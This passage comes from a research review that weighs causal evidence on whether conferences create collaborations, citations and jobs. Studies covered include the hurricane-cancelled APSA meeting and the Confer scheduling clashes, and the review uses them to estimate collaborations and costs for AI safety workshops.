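The comparison can't support that conclusion. The controls were 93 individuals who had no particular reason to work with each other, so almost any real research group would have had a denser network. Some members were writing together before the programme began, and the founders then brought in others. The matching also used career totals that included the years after members joined. If CIFAR made its members more productive, the matching would have hidden that benefit by pairing them with equally productive controls.

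Even the count of collaborations is doubtful in this field, because the data include several thousand papers with more than 1,000 authors each, and two people can count as co-authors without ever having spoken. A fairer test would compare the programme with groups that applied for similar funding and narrowly missed it. Two of the three researchers had worked at CIFAR but left before writing the paper.

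### Conferences cancelled by the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic cancelled far more conferences than Hurricane Isaac did, but no study appears to isolate the effect of those cancellations on collaboration. The effect is hard to isolate because laboratories also closed, parents looked after children at home, and many scientists switched to studying the virus. Almost every field lost its meetings, so there was no obvious unaffected group for comparison.

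Venturini and colleagues describe the pandemic as a natural experiment in new ways of working, but their before-and-after figures combine the effects of all these changes. They report a rise in collaboration between institutions, which does not mean that conferences are unnecessary. Collaboration might have risen faster if conferences had continued, and online meetings may have replaced some of the lost contact, as the Scialog results suggest they can.

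*Remote talks* gives clearer evidence of a change in who presents work to whom. When economics departments moved their seminars online, the average distance between the speaker's institution and the host's rose by 32%. Women and the most productive economists each gave a larger share of the talks. The study did not measure whether speakers and hosts later worked together.

Early in the pandemic, McQuillin, a researcher on the hurricane study, predicted in Times Higher Education's *Conference cancellations could have ‘big impact’ on research* that new academics could suffer disproportionately. This is still a forecast, but researchers could test it by comparing annual meetings held in February 2020 with those scheduled for that April, using earlier years to adjust for the usual differences between them. Both groups of academics went through the same lockdowns, but only the February group had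 just met.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the main studies in rough order of how well they deal with selection.

| Study | Source of variation | Outcome | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | New budget airline routes | Joint papers by pairs of chemists | +66% (31% to 110%); +17% between regions | Measures cheaper visits, not conferences |
| *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* | Countries gaining visa-free entry to China | Joint preprints per month | About +14% (4% to 25%) | Effect appears too soon to come from new projects |
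| Staudt and colleagues | Accepting or declining an invitation | Joint papers within the invited group | No visible change | Could not detect a few additional pairs |
| Chai and Freeman | Attendees and matched non-attendees, with instruments | Papers with other attendees | About +0.09 a year for newcomers | Doubtful instruments; controls may not have wanted to attend |
| Buehler and colleagues | Members and matched co-authors | Network density and citations | Denser network; citation impact 3.63 against 2.78 | Controls were never a group |

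## Citations, jobs and careers

A conference can help someone's career even if they don't find a new co-author there. People who hear their talk may cite the paper, and an employer they meet may later offer them a job. The evidence that conferences get work noticed is fairly good, because studies of political scientists and computer scientists both found an effect using quite different methods. The evidence that they get people hired is much weaker. The hurricane cancelled job interviews as well as talks, but the published figures can't show whether anyone missed out on a job as a result.

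### Papers that nobody presented

Lopez de Leon and McQuillin compared the same two series of political science meetings as Campos and colleagues did, but followed papers instead of people. Their data cover 29,142 papers on the programmes from 2009 to 2012. The citation results use only 15,144 of these, because they looked up every APSA paper on Google Scholar but only a random fifth of the Midwest ones.

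Four years after the cancelled meeting, 14.5% of its papers had at least one citation. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin estimate that the share would have been 5.7 percentage points (39%) higher if the meeting had gone ahead. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 11.2 points, so the effect could be anywhere from tiny to very large.

They also compared papers by the same author at different meetings, and repeated both analyses on a smaller set of APSA and Midwest papers with closely matched characteristics. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of papers with at least one citation, with 95% margins of error.

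| Comparison | Two years after the 2012 meetings | Four years after |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −3.3 ± 3.6 | −5.7 ± 5.5 |
| All papers, same author | −8.2 ± 5.0 | −9.1 ± 7.1 |
| Matched papers | −3.9 ± 5.3 | −4.7 ± 7.1 |
| Matched papers, same author | −12.7 ± 8.6 | −8.8 ± 11.1 |

All eight estimates are negative, which is reassuring, but they overlap too much to count as eight separate pieces of evidence. The larger ones are hard to believe. Only 7.1% of papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited after two years, so a loss of 8.2 points would mean that the meeting normally more than doubles that share. The effect on the share of papers with five or more citations after four years is also unclear, at −2.3 ± 4.4 points. The meeting seems to help some papers get a first citation or two, but there is no good evidence that it makes them influential.

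The searches took place on fixed dates, so older papers had longer to attract citations. By the later search, a 2009 paper had had seven years and a 2012 paper only four. The regression removes the effect of this extra time as long as it was the same for both meetings. To allow for a steady difference between them, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin also assumed that the gap between APSA and Midwest papers would have followed a straight line. They extended that line from the three earlier years to predict the gap for 2012. If each year counts equally, the predicted gap is

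(4 × the 2011 gap + the 2010 gap − 2 × the 2009 gap) ÷ 3.

Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points therefore give a prediction of 4. But if the 2011 gap were one point too high by chance, the prediction and the estimated loss from the cancellation would both be 1.3 points too high. As with the collaboration results, the published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they ignore chance differences between whole meetings.

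Conference papers are also hard to track. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin found only about 27% of them on Google Scholar in the first search, and counted the rest as having no citations. A match required a similar title and exactly the same authors. If a presenter met someone at the meeting who then joined the paper as a co-author, they would have counted the paper as having no citations, making the meeting look less useful than it was.

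### Better papers or better-known papers

A conference could lead to citations in two ways. People who hear about a paper may cite it, which Lopez de Leon and McQuillin call advertisement. Comments and encouragement at the meeting may also help the author improve and finish the paper, which they call maturation.

The cancellation seems to have stopped some papers from progressing. Two years later, papers from the cancelled meeting were 5.8 percentage points (±5.2) less likely to appear on Google Scholar. The drop was still 4.4 points (±4.3) when the researchers ignored papers available only on the Social Science Research Network. They checked this because APSA encouraged its presenters to upload their papers there, and fewer may have done so after the cancellation.

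To test whether talks advertise papers, the researchers checked who had cited each paper, excluding self-citations. If people cite papers because they heard the talk, losing the meeting should mainly reduce citations from other participants.

| Cited by at least one academic who was... | Average | Change, all papers | Change, same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the conference programme | 10.7% | −1.6 ± 4.5 | −5.3 ± 6.1 |
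| in the same session | 1.9% | −1.2 ± 1.5 | −2.4 ± 2.5 |
| not on the programme | 16.4% | −4.1 ± 5.3 | −7.6 ± 6.9 |

Only the last figure in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. In that comparison, citations from participants and from outsiders both fell by about 45% relative to their averages, which looks more like maturation than advertisement. Citations from people in the same session fell by more than 100% of their average, which may reflect advertisement within the room, but a fall larger than the average itself suggests that the estimate is too large. Only about 280 papers in the sample had a citation from someone in their session, and "in the same session" covers only the chair, the discussants and the other presenters. Other audience members would count as participants if they were on the programme and as outsiders if not.

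Papers might also have received some advertisement despite the storm, because APSA mailed a printed programme listing them to everyone who had been due to take part.

Lopez de Leon and McQuillin found the clearest overall gains among less established authors, such as those with no earlier publications or from universities outside the top ten. Established authors showed no clear overall gain, but they lost citations from people in their own session. The researchers conclude that newcomers benefit mainly from improving their papers and established authors from advertising them. This is plausible, since newcomers probably have fewer people to ask for comments and well-known speakers may draw larger audiences. But the conclusion rests on dozens of comparisons between small groups, some of which would look significant by chance. Newcomers probably benefit, but it's less certain that they benefit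 more than others.

### Talks that clash

Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, isolated the effect of the talks. They used data from Confer, an app for planning schedules at 25 computer science conferences. Users marked the papers that interested them with a "Like" and received a personal timetable. Sometimes two papers a user liked were presented at the same time, so the user could see only one. All the papers were available online in their final form, so comments at the conference could not have improved them. Any effect on citations must come from people noticing the work or paying more attention to it.

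For each user and each paper they liked, the outcome *Y* is 1 if the user cited the paper within two years and 0 if not. The regression is

*Y* = *τ*/(*c* + 1) + *P* + *U* + *ε*.

- *c* is the number of other papers the user liked in the same time slot. With no clash the first term is *τ*, with one clash it is *τ*/2 and with two it is *τ*/3.
- *P* is a separate amount for each paper, which accounts for its quality, its topic and its place in the programme.
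- *U* is a separate amount for each user, which accounts for how often they cite things in general.
- *ε* is whatever remains.

Because of *P*, the researchers compare people who liked the same paper. Ana and Ben may both want to hear that paper presented, but Ben also likes a talk scheduled at the same time. The researchers ask whether Ana is more likely than Ben to cite the paper later.

The data include 2,481 users and 83,726 Likes. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that users with no chance of seeing a talk would have cited 2.4% of the papers they liked, and that a full chance of seeing it added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval about 0.9 to 2.1). A single scheduling clash halves that chance, which lowers the citation rate by about 0.75 points. These are the effects of being free to attend, and people don't go to every talk they like. If they went to only half the talks they were free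 to attend, hearing a talk would add about 3 points.

Talks also drew attention to papers that people had not planned to hear. Someone who comes for one paper often stays for the rest of the session. For papers that a user had not liked but that were in the same session as one they had, the chance to attend raised the citation rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. Counting both liked and other papers, Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that the talks led to about 1,345 additional cases of a user citing a paper, or roughly one for every two users. In 30.5% of these cases, the user had not liked the paper.

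For papers that users had liked, the effect grew from 1.5 points after two years to 2.4 after five, though the five-year figure covers fewer conferences. If talks had merely led people to cite sooner what they would have cited anyway, the effect should have shrunk over time.

Clashes were not random, however. The app may have shown users that two papers clashed before they chose which to like. If they dropped the less interesting one, the paper they kept would have no clash and would also be one they especially wanted to cite, which would exaggerate the effect. Teplitskiy and colleagues recognise this risk, but their adjustments for each user and paper don't remove it, because it comes from a particular user's interest in a particular paper. Still, the study covers many meetings and thousands of people, so unlike the hurricane study, it doesn't depend on what happened to one conference in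 one year. Most of the data come from two conferences on how people use computers, so the size of the effect is less certain for other fields.

The gains were largest for papers close to the user's own research. The table divides papers into quarters by how similar their titles and abstracts were to the user's earlier work.

| Similarity to the user's own research | Gain for papers the user liked | Gain for others in the session |
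|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | +2.7 points | +1.9 points |
| Second quarter | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Third quarter | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Most distant quarter | +1.0 | −0.1 |

Researchers can't keep up with everything that appears online, so they can miss work close to their own until they see a talk on it. The pattern resembles that of joint grant applications at the Harvard symposium, where the increase came entirely from people in the same clinical area. However, people in the same area at Harvard cited each other less after sharing a room. This may be because the Harvard posters described ideas for future grants, while the computer scientists presented finished papers that anyone could cite.

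### Hearing the talk and knowing the speaker

Head, Li and Minondo studied the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large American conference, between 1990 and 2009. Minondo (2020) reports in *Comments are welcome* that mathematicians were more likely to cite someone who had been at the same meeting, and more likely still if they had been in the session where that person presented the paper. However, people choose meetings and sessions by interest, and would cite papers on their own topic anyway. This result is useful mainly because it agrees with the better-controlled one from computer science.

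Getting to know a researcher over time may increase citations more than hearing a single talk. Among the grant reviewers in *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, citations rose more for pairs who had met more often. Tham takes this as a sign that getting to know someone matters as well as learning that their work exists. If awareness were all that mattered, repeated meetings should add little, because hearing of a paper once is enough to make people aware of it. But panel members judge research proposals together, which gives them a much closer view of each other's thinking than most conference conversations do. Reviewers who serve together for longer may also have more in common.

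Comments from colleagues could matter too. Minondo studied published papers that economists had written as doctoral students. Papers presented at more conferences appeared in better journals, but the link disappeared once he adjusted for how many people had commented on the paper and how many seminars the author had given. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of seminars was associated with a 31% higher journal impact factor, and an increase of one standard deviation in the number of commenters with a 16% higher one.

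Conferences may still help authors despite this result. If Ana meets Ben at a conference and he comments on her draft, his comments are a benefit of the conference, but adjusting for comments removes that benefit from the estimate. The study also includes only papers published in journals, so it would miss any effect on whether people finished their papers, which was part of the evidence in the hurricane study. Data on conference papers are also limited, because 411 of the 685 papers had not been presented at any conference.

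An additional citation or two is unlikely to decide who gets a job, and none of these studies tested whether the extra citations helped authors get one.

### The job interviews that the storm cancelled

Employers also recruited at the annual APSA meeting. According to APSA, its job service listed the employers who planned to interview there and the candidates who would attend, so that they could arrange interviews in advance. Employers could reserve a table for interviews. Campos and colleagues describe these interviews as an initial screening, after which departments invited a few candidates to campus. The jobs usually began a year later.

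The cancellation led departments to call off or postpone many interviews, Higher Ed Dive reported at the time. Department chairs said that a first interview in person could be invaluable, but that they could easily hold these by Skype or telephone. David Primo, who ran graduate studies at the University of Rochester, said that many research universities already did without preliminary interviews and predicted that the interviews would become obsolete.

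These were the views of people doing the hiring, and candidates had more at stake. In a statement that Brintnall quotes, APSA's president and president-elect called the cancellation "a particular problem for the untenured members of our association", meaning those without a permanent post. Many of them had been counting on the meeting.

Even in a normal year, the meeting may not have been central to hiring. In *APSA*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, a political scientist wrote that most departments went straight to campus visits or held telephone interviews first. The blogger was responding to a petition that asked APSA to move the meeting, partly because it fell before most application deadlines. The blogger opposed giving the meeting a larger role in hiring, arguing that attending could easily cost a graduate student more than $1,000 and that employers would learn little from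 a half-hour interview in a hotel room that they couldn't learn by telephone.

Campos and colleagues used placement figures to check whether the cancellation had hurt candidates. They write that the proportion who found academic work in 2012–13 exactly matched that of the years before and after, but the figures, from APSA's *Six Years of Political Science Doctoral Student Placement, 2009-2014* (2015), are very close but not identical.

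| Outcome for job candidates | 2011–12 | 2012–13 (meeting cancelled) | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track or other teaching post | 59.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Postdoctoral post | 10.1% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Either of these | 69.2% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| No job found | 17.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |

The share in teaching posts fell by 3.7 points in the year of the storm, while the share in short-term research posts rose. Missed interviews may have led some candidates to settle for a postdoc, but the share in teaching posts had already been falling for two years, from 63.0% in 2009–10, and it hardly recovered in 2013–14, when the meeting took place as usual. There were also fewer vacancies. Inside Higher Ed reported that assistant professor jobs listed with APSA fell by 9%, from 586 in 2011–12 to 531 in 2012–13.

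The data are too rough to settle the question. Only 37 doctoral programmes reported on their students in 2011–12, compared with 80 the following year, so part of any change may be due to differences in which programmes replied. Even if the students had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 3.7-point drop would be about 7 points.

Better data of the same kind would not help much, because totals can't show who got the jobs. Suppose 100 candidates are competing for 60 posts. In a normal year, Ana impresses a department at the meeting and gets a post that would otherwise have gone to Ben. When a storm cancels the meeting, Ben gets it. The placement rate is 60% in both cases, even though the meeting affected both careers. The total would change only if the interviews affected how many posts departments filled. Employers might also have hired the same number of people but made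 worse choices, which the placement rate would not show either.

To measure the effect on hiring, researchers would need a list of which departments had booked interviews with which candidates. They could then check whether departments were less likely to hire the candidates they had planned to interview in New Orleans than those they had booked in earlier years. Nobody appears to have published such a list.

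Campos and colleagues tested for career effects indirectly. They used participants who had never published as a rough proxy for people at the start of their careers, and later publication as a rough sign that they had stayed in academia. The effects of the conference's cancellation were weak and did not point clearly in either direction. But many of these participants were probably students who were not yet looking for a job, and someone can lose a good post to a rival and still go on to publish. The result makes it unlikely that large numbers left academia, but provides little evidence about who got which job.

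### A workshop with places decided by lot

The best evidence that a short event can affect an academic career comes from CeMENT, the American Economic Association status-of-women committee's mentoring workshop for female assistant professors of economics. More women applied than the workshop could take, so the organisers chose among them at random, and researchers followed both those admitted and those turned away.

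Blau, Currie, Croson and Ginther published early results in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010), which followed women who had applied in 2004, 2006 and 2008. After five years, the 2004 applicants who had won a place had, on average, three more publications and 0.4 more grants from the two main federal research funders than those who had not. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. The effects after three years, for the 2004 and 2006 groups combined, were smaller.

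These are very large effects for a workshop of about two days. The five-year figures come from a single year's applicants, so they could easily overstate the benefit. The later results are more important because they measure careers directly. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (2020), Ginther, Currie, Blau and Croson found that women who had won a place were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 economics departments.

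Campos and colleagues call the workshop "arguably similar to a small conference", but it differs from one in important ways. The organisers put participants in small groups with senior economists from their own field, who read and commented on their work. Participants also received advice on publishing, applying for grants and getting tenure. They met other women at the same stage, and could stay in touch with them and with their mentors for years. Any of these could have produced the results, and the trial can't separate their effects because everyone who won a place received all of them. If the advice on grants produced most of the benefit, a conference that only introduced people to each other would achieve little of it.

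The women who won a place at the workshop and those who missed out were all free to attend the usual economics conferences. The results therefore show what the workshop added to an ordinary career that already includes conferences, rather than the effect of going to conferences versus not going.

Top departments have a limited number of tenured posts, so, as with the job interviews, some of the women's gains may have come at the expense of other economists, including women who applied for the workshop and lost the draw. As with the pairs at the Harvard symposium, this would widen the gap between participants and those who lost the draw without any overall gain. That matters less if the aim is to help women in a profession where they are a minority, but the effect on the participants still isn't the same as the effect on the profession.

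### New acquaintances and new jobs

Outside academia, there is strong evidence that adding acquaintances can change where people work. Sociologists have long argued that people often hear about jobs through acquaintances ("weak ties") rather than close friends, because their close friends tend to know about the same openings they do. Comparing people with many acquaintances to people with few is a poor test of this, since outgoing people may be better at finding jobs for other reasons.

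Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues dealt with this problem in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022) by analysing experiments on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. LinkedIn had randomly varied its recommendations of people to add as contacts, so that some users saw more potential weak ties than others. The experiments involved more than 20 million people over five years, during which users made about two billion new connections and started some 600,000 new jobs. The job total includes jobs that the experiments did not cause.

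The researchers found that weaker ties helped people change jobs more than stronger ties did, but only up to a point. When they measured strength by the number of contacts two people had in common, moderately weak ties worked best. When they measured it by how much two people interacted on the site, the weakest ties worked best. Weak ties helped most in industries that relied heavily on digital technology, while strong ties were more useful in other industries.

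This makes it plausible that people find jobs through someone they met briefly at a conference. But an online connection differs from a meeting. Adding a contact takes one click, so a LinkedIn user can gain dozens in the time one conversation takes. Many of the people the site recommends are also former colleagues or classmates, so a new connection may be someone the user already knows. In that case, connecting makes it easier to see where that person works and to message them, but it doesn't introduce two strangers.

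Ben may learn from ten minutes with Ana at a conference that she understands his problem and would be pleasant to work with, and he could then recommend her with some confidence. An online connection can't give him that, so one meeting should be worth more than one such connection, but nobody has run an experiment that compares the two. The number of contacts also matters. Researchers studying 20 million users can detect an effect that changes very few careers, and someone at a conference may make only five or ten new acquaintances.

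Universities also hire differently from companies. A company may hire someone because an employee passed on their name, whereas a university usually advertises a post and has a committee compare the applicants. An acquaintance could still tell a candidate about an academic job or recommend them, but has less power to get them hired. The LinkedIn experiments, like the placement figures, also don't show how many of the people who changed jobs through a contact took a post that someone else would have filled.

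## What the findings imply for AI safety conferences

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI safety conference causes collaborations or job offers. Organisers and funders therefore have to rely on studies of political scientists, medical researchers and other academics. The results of the hurricane and Harvard studies, scaled by the number of participants, suggest that a 200-person workshop would lead to about four collaborations that would not otherwise have happened. This estimate is very rough, and AI safety differs from those fields in ways that could make the true number higher or lower.

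### The main events

The largest events come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them work on AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conference series, EA Global. The London conference in June 2025 had 1,596 attendees and a net cost of about $850 each, according to EA Global (2025). The organisers think more than 10,000 meetings probably took place over the weekend. According to *EA Global*, the 2026 London conference offered three days of talks, workshops and networking. Local organisers run smaller versions called EAGx. James Herbert, who led the one in Amsterdam in December 2025, reports 517 attendees at a cost of €387 each, and EAGxAustralasia gives costs of $382 to $452 per attendee, excluding travel support.

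FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the Alignment Workshops, which focus more closely on AI safety research. Over 300 researchers attended the two-day workshop in December 2025, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. The programme combined talks and breakout discussions, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop* also lists time for one-on-one conversations. FAR.AI reports in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that the next workshop drew more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts. On its *Events* page, FAR.AI says it wants people to collaborate, exchange ideas and form lasting connections.

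The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) brought more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to Paris in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). Researchers from DFKI, a German AI research centre, helped organise a workshop there to strengthen collaboration between disciplines, according to DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* (2026). The association's first conference, in 2025, was free but by invitation only, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

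Several smaller events serve particular groups. ILIAD has announced a free five-day conference in August 2026 on mathematical approaches to alignment, where 150 to 200 attendees will propose and lead their own sessions. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) announced a meeting of 250 selected people from AI companies, government, academia, journalism and elsewhere. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists the Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford as a free one-day event that welcomes people with no research experience.

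The evidence that these organisers publish consists mostly of attendees' own reports, which do not identify a causal effect.

### Scaling the results to 200 people

A workshop with 200 participants has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. At Harvard, sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together by about 0.12 percentage points. If every pair at the workshop gained that much, the number of extra collaborations would be

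19,900 × 0.0012 ≈ 24.

The cancelled APSA meeting cost political science about 76 collaborating pairs out of 8.8 million. Carrying that rate over gives

19,900 × 76 / 8,800,000 ≈ 0.17,

or one extra collaboration for every six workshops. The first answer is about 140 times the second.

Most of the gap arises because the rate per pair falls as meetings get larger. Each scientist at the symposium shared a room with about 33 others, while each political scientist shared a programme with about 4,200.

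Two readers argued over the same point in the comments on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023). One assumed that connections rise with the square of attendance. The other replied that a day has only so many half-hour slots, so doubling attendance lets people be choosier but doesn't let them hold four times as many meetings. The second view fits the two studies much better, because their results nearly agree when we count people instead of pairs.

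| | Harvard symposium | APSA meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 402 | 4,203 |
| Pairs exposed to the room or meeting | 6,702 | 8.8 million |
| Extra collaborating pairs | about 8 | about 76 |
| Extra pairs per 100,000 pairs | about 120 | about 0.9 |
| Extra pairs per 100 participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Carried over to 200 people, by pair | 24 | 0.17 |
| Carried over to 200 people, by participant | 4.0 | 3.6 |

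The figure of 24 is possible. The Harvard scientists spent 90 minutes in rooms of about 33. To put all 19,900 pairs in a room together for that long, a workshop would need at least six or seven sessions, or nearly ten hours, in which everyone is grouped with new people each time. If every session worked as well as the first, each would add about four collaborations. Later sessions would probably add fewer, because someone who has already found a partner has less time for another.

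The similarity between the two studies' per-participant estimates may also be a coincidence. The Harvard study counted grant applications, and the hurricane study counted papers. Many joint applications never lead to a paper, so the Harvard effect would probably look smaller if it were measured in papers. But the Harvard estimate covers only the effect of sharing a room for 90 minutes. It leaves out any effect the rest of the symposium had on people in different rooms, whereas the hurricane study measured the effect of losing a whole four-day meeting.

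Both estimates are also imprecise. For 200 people, the Harvard study's interval runs from slightly below zero to about nine extra collaborations, and the interval from the hurricane study's regression on pairs runs from about zero to six. With ranges this wide, the two central estimates could easily have been far apart even if the true effects were the same, or similar even if the true effects differed.

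The matched comparison at the Gordon conferences suggests a larger effect. For newcomers, it found an estimated 0.09 additional joint papers per person per year, which would be about nine a year for 200 people if each paper had two of them as authors. But attendees may have been keener to collaborate than the people they were matched with. Four extra collaborations is a reasonable starting point for a 200-person workshop, though the true number could be close to zero or above ten.

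### What each collaboration would cost

At EA Global London's net cost of $850 per person, a workshop for 200 people would cost $170,000. That is a realistic budget for a short meeting, since Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $166,500 grant for a two-day Alignment Workshop in 2023.

| How the effect carries over | Extra collaborations | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
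| Harvard effect for every pair | 24 | about $7,000 |
| Either study, by participant | about 4 | about $42,500 |
| APSA effect for every pair | 0.17 | about $1 million |

The middle row is the most plausible, but some meetings cost much more per person. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* records two grants totalling $326,630 for the 2025 ILIAD conference, which ILIAD advertised as a five-day event for more than 100 people. With 100 attendees, that would be about $3,270 each, or roughly $160,000 per extra collaboration, and less if more people came. The effect per person might also be larger than at a two-day workshop, because people have much longer to find a partner and start working.

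These figures exclude the participants' time. Two eight-hour days for 200 people is 3,200 hours, or 800 hours for each of the four collaborations. If an hour of a participant's time is worth $50, the time costs $160,000, nearly as much as the event itself. The poster sessions at Harvard took only about 75 hours for each extra pair, partly because they lasted a single evening and partly because that figure excludes the rest of the symposium.

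Organisers of EA conferences usually calculate the cost per "connection" instead. EAGxCambridge's organisers estimated that it led to about 4,200 new connections at around £53 each. Making a connection is much easier than starting a joint project. Attendees in Amsterdam reported ten new connections each, so 100 of them would report 1,000. If they also formed two extra collaborations, that would be one for every 500 connections, or £26,500 per collaboration at £53 per connection.

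A collaboration could be worth far more than the $42,500 price if it produces an important safety technique, or far less if it produces a paper that adds little to what the two researchers would have written separately. Conferences have benefits besides collaborations. The study of clashing talks in computer science found that people hear about work they would otherwise have overlooked. At EA Global in New York in 2025, 41 people also pledged to give away 10% of their income and 37 made a trial pledge, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

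### Why the effect could be larger in AI safety

Many people at AI safety events are new to the field and know few others in it. If conferences work by making partners easier to find, these newcomers should gain the most, but neither the Gordon nor the Dagstuhl study found a clear advantage for newcomers. The best support for the idea is that less established political scientists gained citations.

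Selective admission may also keep out the people who most need introductions. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim describes going to the London Alignment Workshop during a research fellowship that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants. The workshop invited only about 15% of the fellows who applied. Anyone who passes both selections probably has better contacts than the typical newcomer. Open events such as the one in Oxford reach people with fewer contacts, but some of those people may not yet be ready to start a research project.

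The distance between attendees is a better reason to expect a larger effect. The hurricane mainly reduced collaboration between people at different institutions, and cheaper flights increased joint papers between distant chemists. AI safety researchers work in universities, companies, nonprofits and government institutes in many countries, and an IASEAI conference brings together people who would otherwise rarely meet. However, a company researcher may need permission to share results or publish with an outsider. Academics seldom do, so the results from political science and chemistry could overstate how often such a conference leads to joint work.

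Organisers could probably increase the effect by assigning some of the meetings. At the Scialog conferences, strangers who were in a small group together were far more likely to apply for funding together than similar pairs who were not. AI safety conferences already include many one-on-one conversations, but participants usually choose whom they meet. Lim scheduled three or four one-on-one meetings a day in London through an app that listed all the attendees. Under the Scialog researchers' formula, a half-hour one-on-one meeting counts as 30 minutes of effective time, twice as much as a 75-minute discussion in a group of ten.

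An app can help people find strangers with the right skills, but it can also help them seek out people they already know, as the executives at the networking party did. Organisers could reduce that problem by reserving two slots a day for assigned meetings, which would leave the rest of the schedule free. Assigned meetings would probably achieve less if participants couldn't apply for seed money, which Scialog offered.

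### Why it could be smaller

AI safety is a small field, and many of its members already meet in a few places. ILIAD and The Curve both take place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, where FAR.AI also runs a coworking space and weekly seminars. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in 2023 that it would lose some of its best-connected attendees if it moved its conferences away from such hubs. That may be a good reason to stay in the hubs, but some participants there could have met without a conference. The political science results suggest that people who already share a workplace gain little from attending the same meeting.

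The Harvard study is a reason not to take this argument too far, because sharing a room seems to have helped even scientists who already worked in the same city. People who live in Berkeley and read the same online forum may therefore know surprisingly little about what their neighbours want to work on. Meetings are also useful when everything is online, since the computer scientists cited papers more after they had a chance to hear the talks, although they could already read every paper.

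Holding events more often reduces the value of each one. FAR.AI held Alignment Workshops in San Diego, London and Seoul within about seven months and planned to increase from two a year to three, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A researcher who missed London in March could have met many of the same people in Seoul in July. The hurricane estimate already partly reflects this, because political scientists could also attend other meetings. But people who attend three workshops in a year with the same colleagues will probably find fewer new partners at the third than at the first. At Scialog, the link between assigned conversations and joint proposals was weakest at the meeting where participants already knew each other best.

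The benefit could be smaller still if collaborations formed at a conference displace others. After the hurricane, articles with people outside the conference rose by about three quarters as much as articles with other participants fell. If the same happened in AI safety, the four collaborations from a 200-person workshop would add only one to the total, and the cost of each additional project would rise from $42,500 to $170,000. But the three-quarters figure is very imprecise.

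Collaborations formed at conferences seem likely to displace others where experienced researchers are scarce. If Ana has time to supervise only one project and agrees at a workshop to work with Ben, she has to turn down Chloe, who emails her the following week. The field gains only if Ben is better suited to the work than Chloe, or if Ana would otherwise have supervised nobody. Conferences may produce better matches, since pairs from the cancelled meeting in the hurricane study published in slightly lower-ranked journals.

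### Jobs

The Centre for Effective Altruism described its main route to impact in 2023 as conversations that move people into higher-impact careers or get them there sooner. The academic evidence is weakest on whether such conversations change careers. The placement figures from the year of the hurricane can't show who missed out on which job. The mentoring workshop that improved female economists' careers offered much more than introductions, so the improvement may not have come from the introductions.

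The effect on hiring could be larger in AI safety than in political science, because companies and nonprofits can act on a personal recommendation more easily than universities can. In the LinkedIn experiments, weak ties also helped most in industries that relied heavily on digital technology. Speakers at the London Alignment Workshop came from organizations including Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so a participant could meet people from several possible employers in two days. But nobody has shown that even the formal interviews at APSA meetings got people jobs they would not have found anyway.

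A single hire could be worth more than several joint papers if it brings someone into the field who would otherwise have stayed out. One such person per 200-person workshop would be 0.5% of the participants. The placement figures from political science are too imprecise to show an effect that small, since their margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The lack of a visible change in those figures is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of this size, which would matter a great deal to an AI safety funder.

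Most job offers would probably do less for the field. If a safety institute meets Ana at a workshop and hires her instead of Ben, who had applied through its website, the field gains only to the extent that she does the job better than he would have. It gains an additional researcher if the institute would otherwise have left the post empty, or if Ben takes another safety job and Ana would otherwise have worked on something unrelated. In all of these cases, attendees can truthfully say that a conference got them a job.

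In the comments on the centre's 2023 post, a staff member said the centre had no particular measure of career changes per dollar. It mostly tracked connections, attendance and how valuable people found the event. In 2026 the centre acknowledged that it still needed better evaluation to judge its overall cost-effectiveness, and it had just hired a director to lead that work.

### Papers that arrive years later

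The political scientists' papers appeared between one and four years after their meetings. On that schedule, a workshop in December 2026 would produce papers between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. Some forecasters think this would be too late to influence the most important decisions about AI. Everyone who wrote the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

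Other forecasters give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. This milestone is much broader than replacing AI researchers, so their disagreement with the earlier forecasts is smaller than the dates suggest. The institute also collected the answers in April and May, before much of the year's progress.

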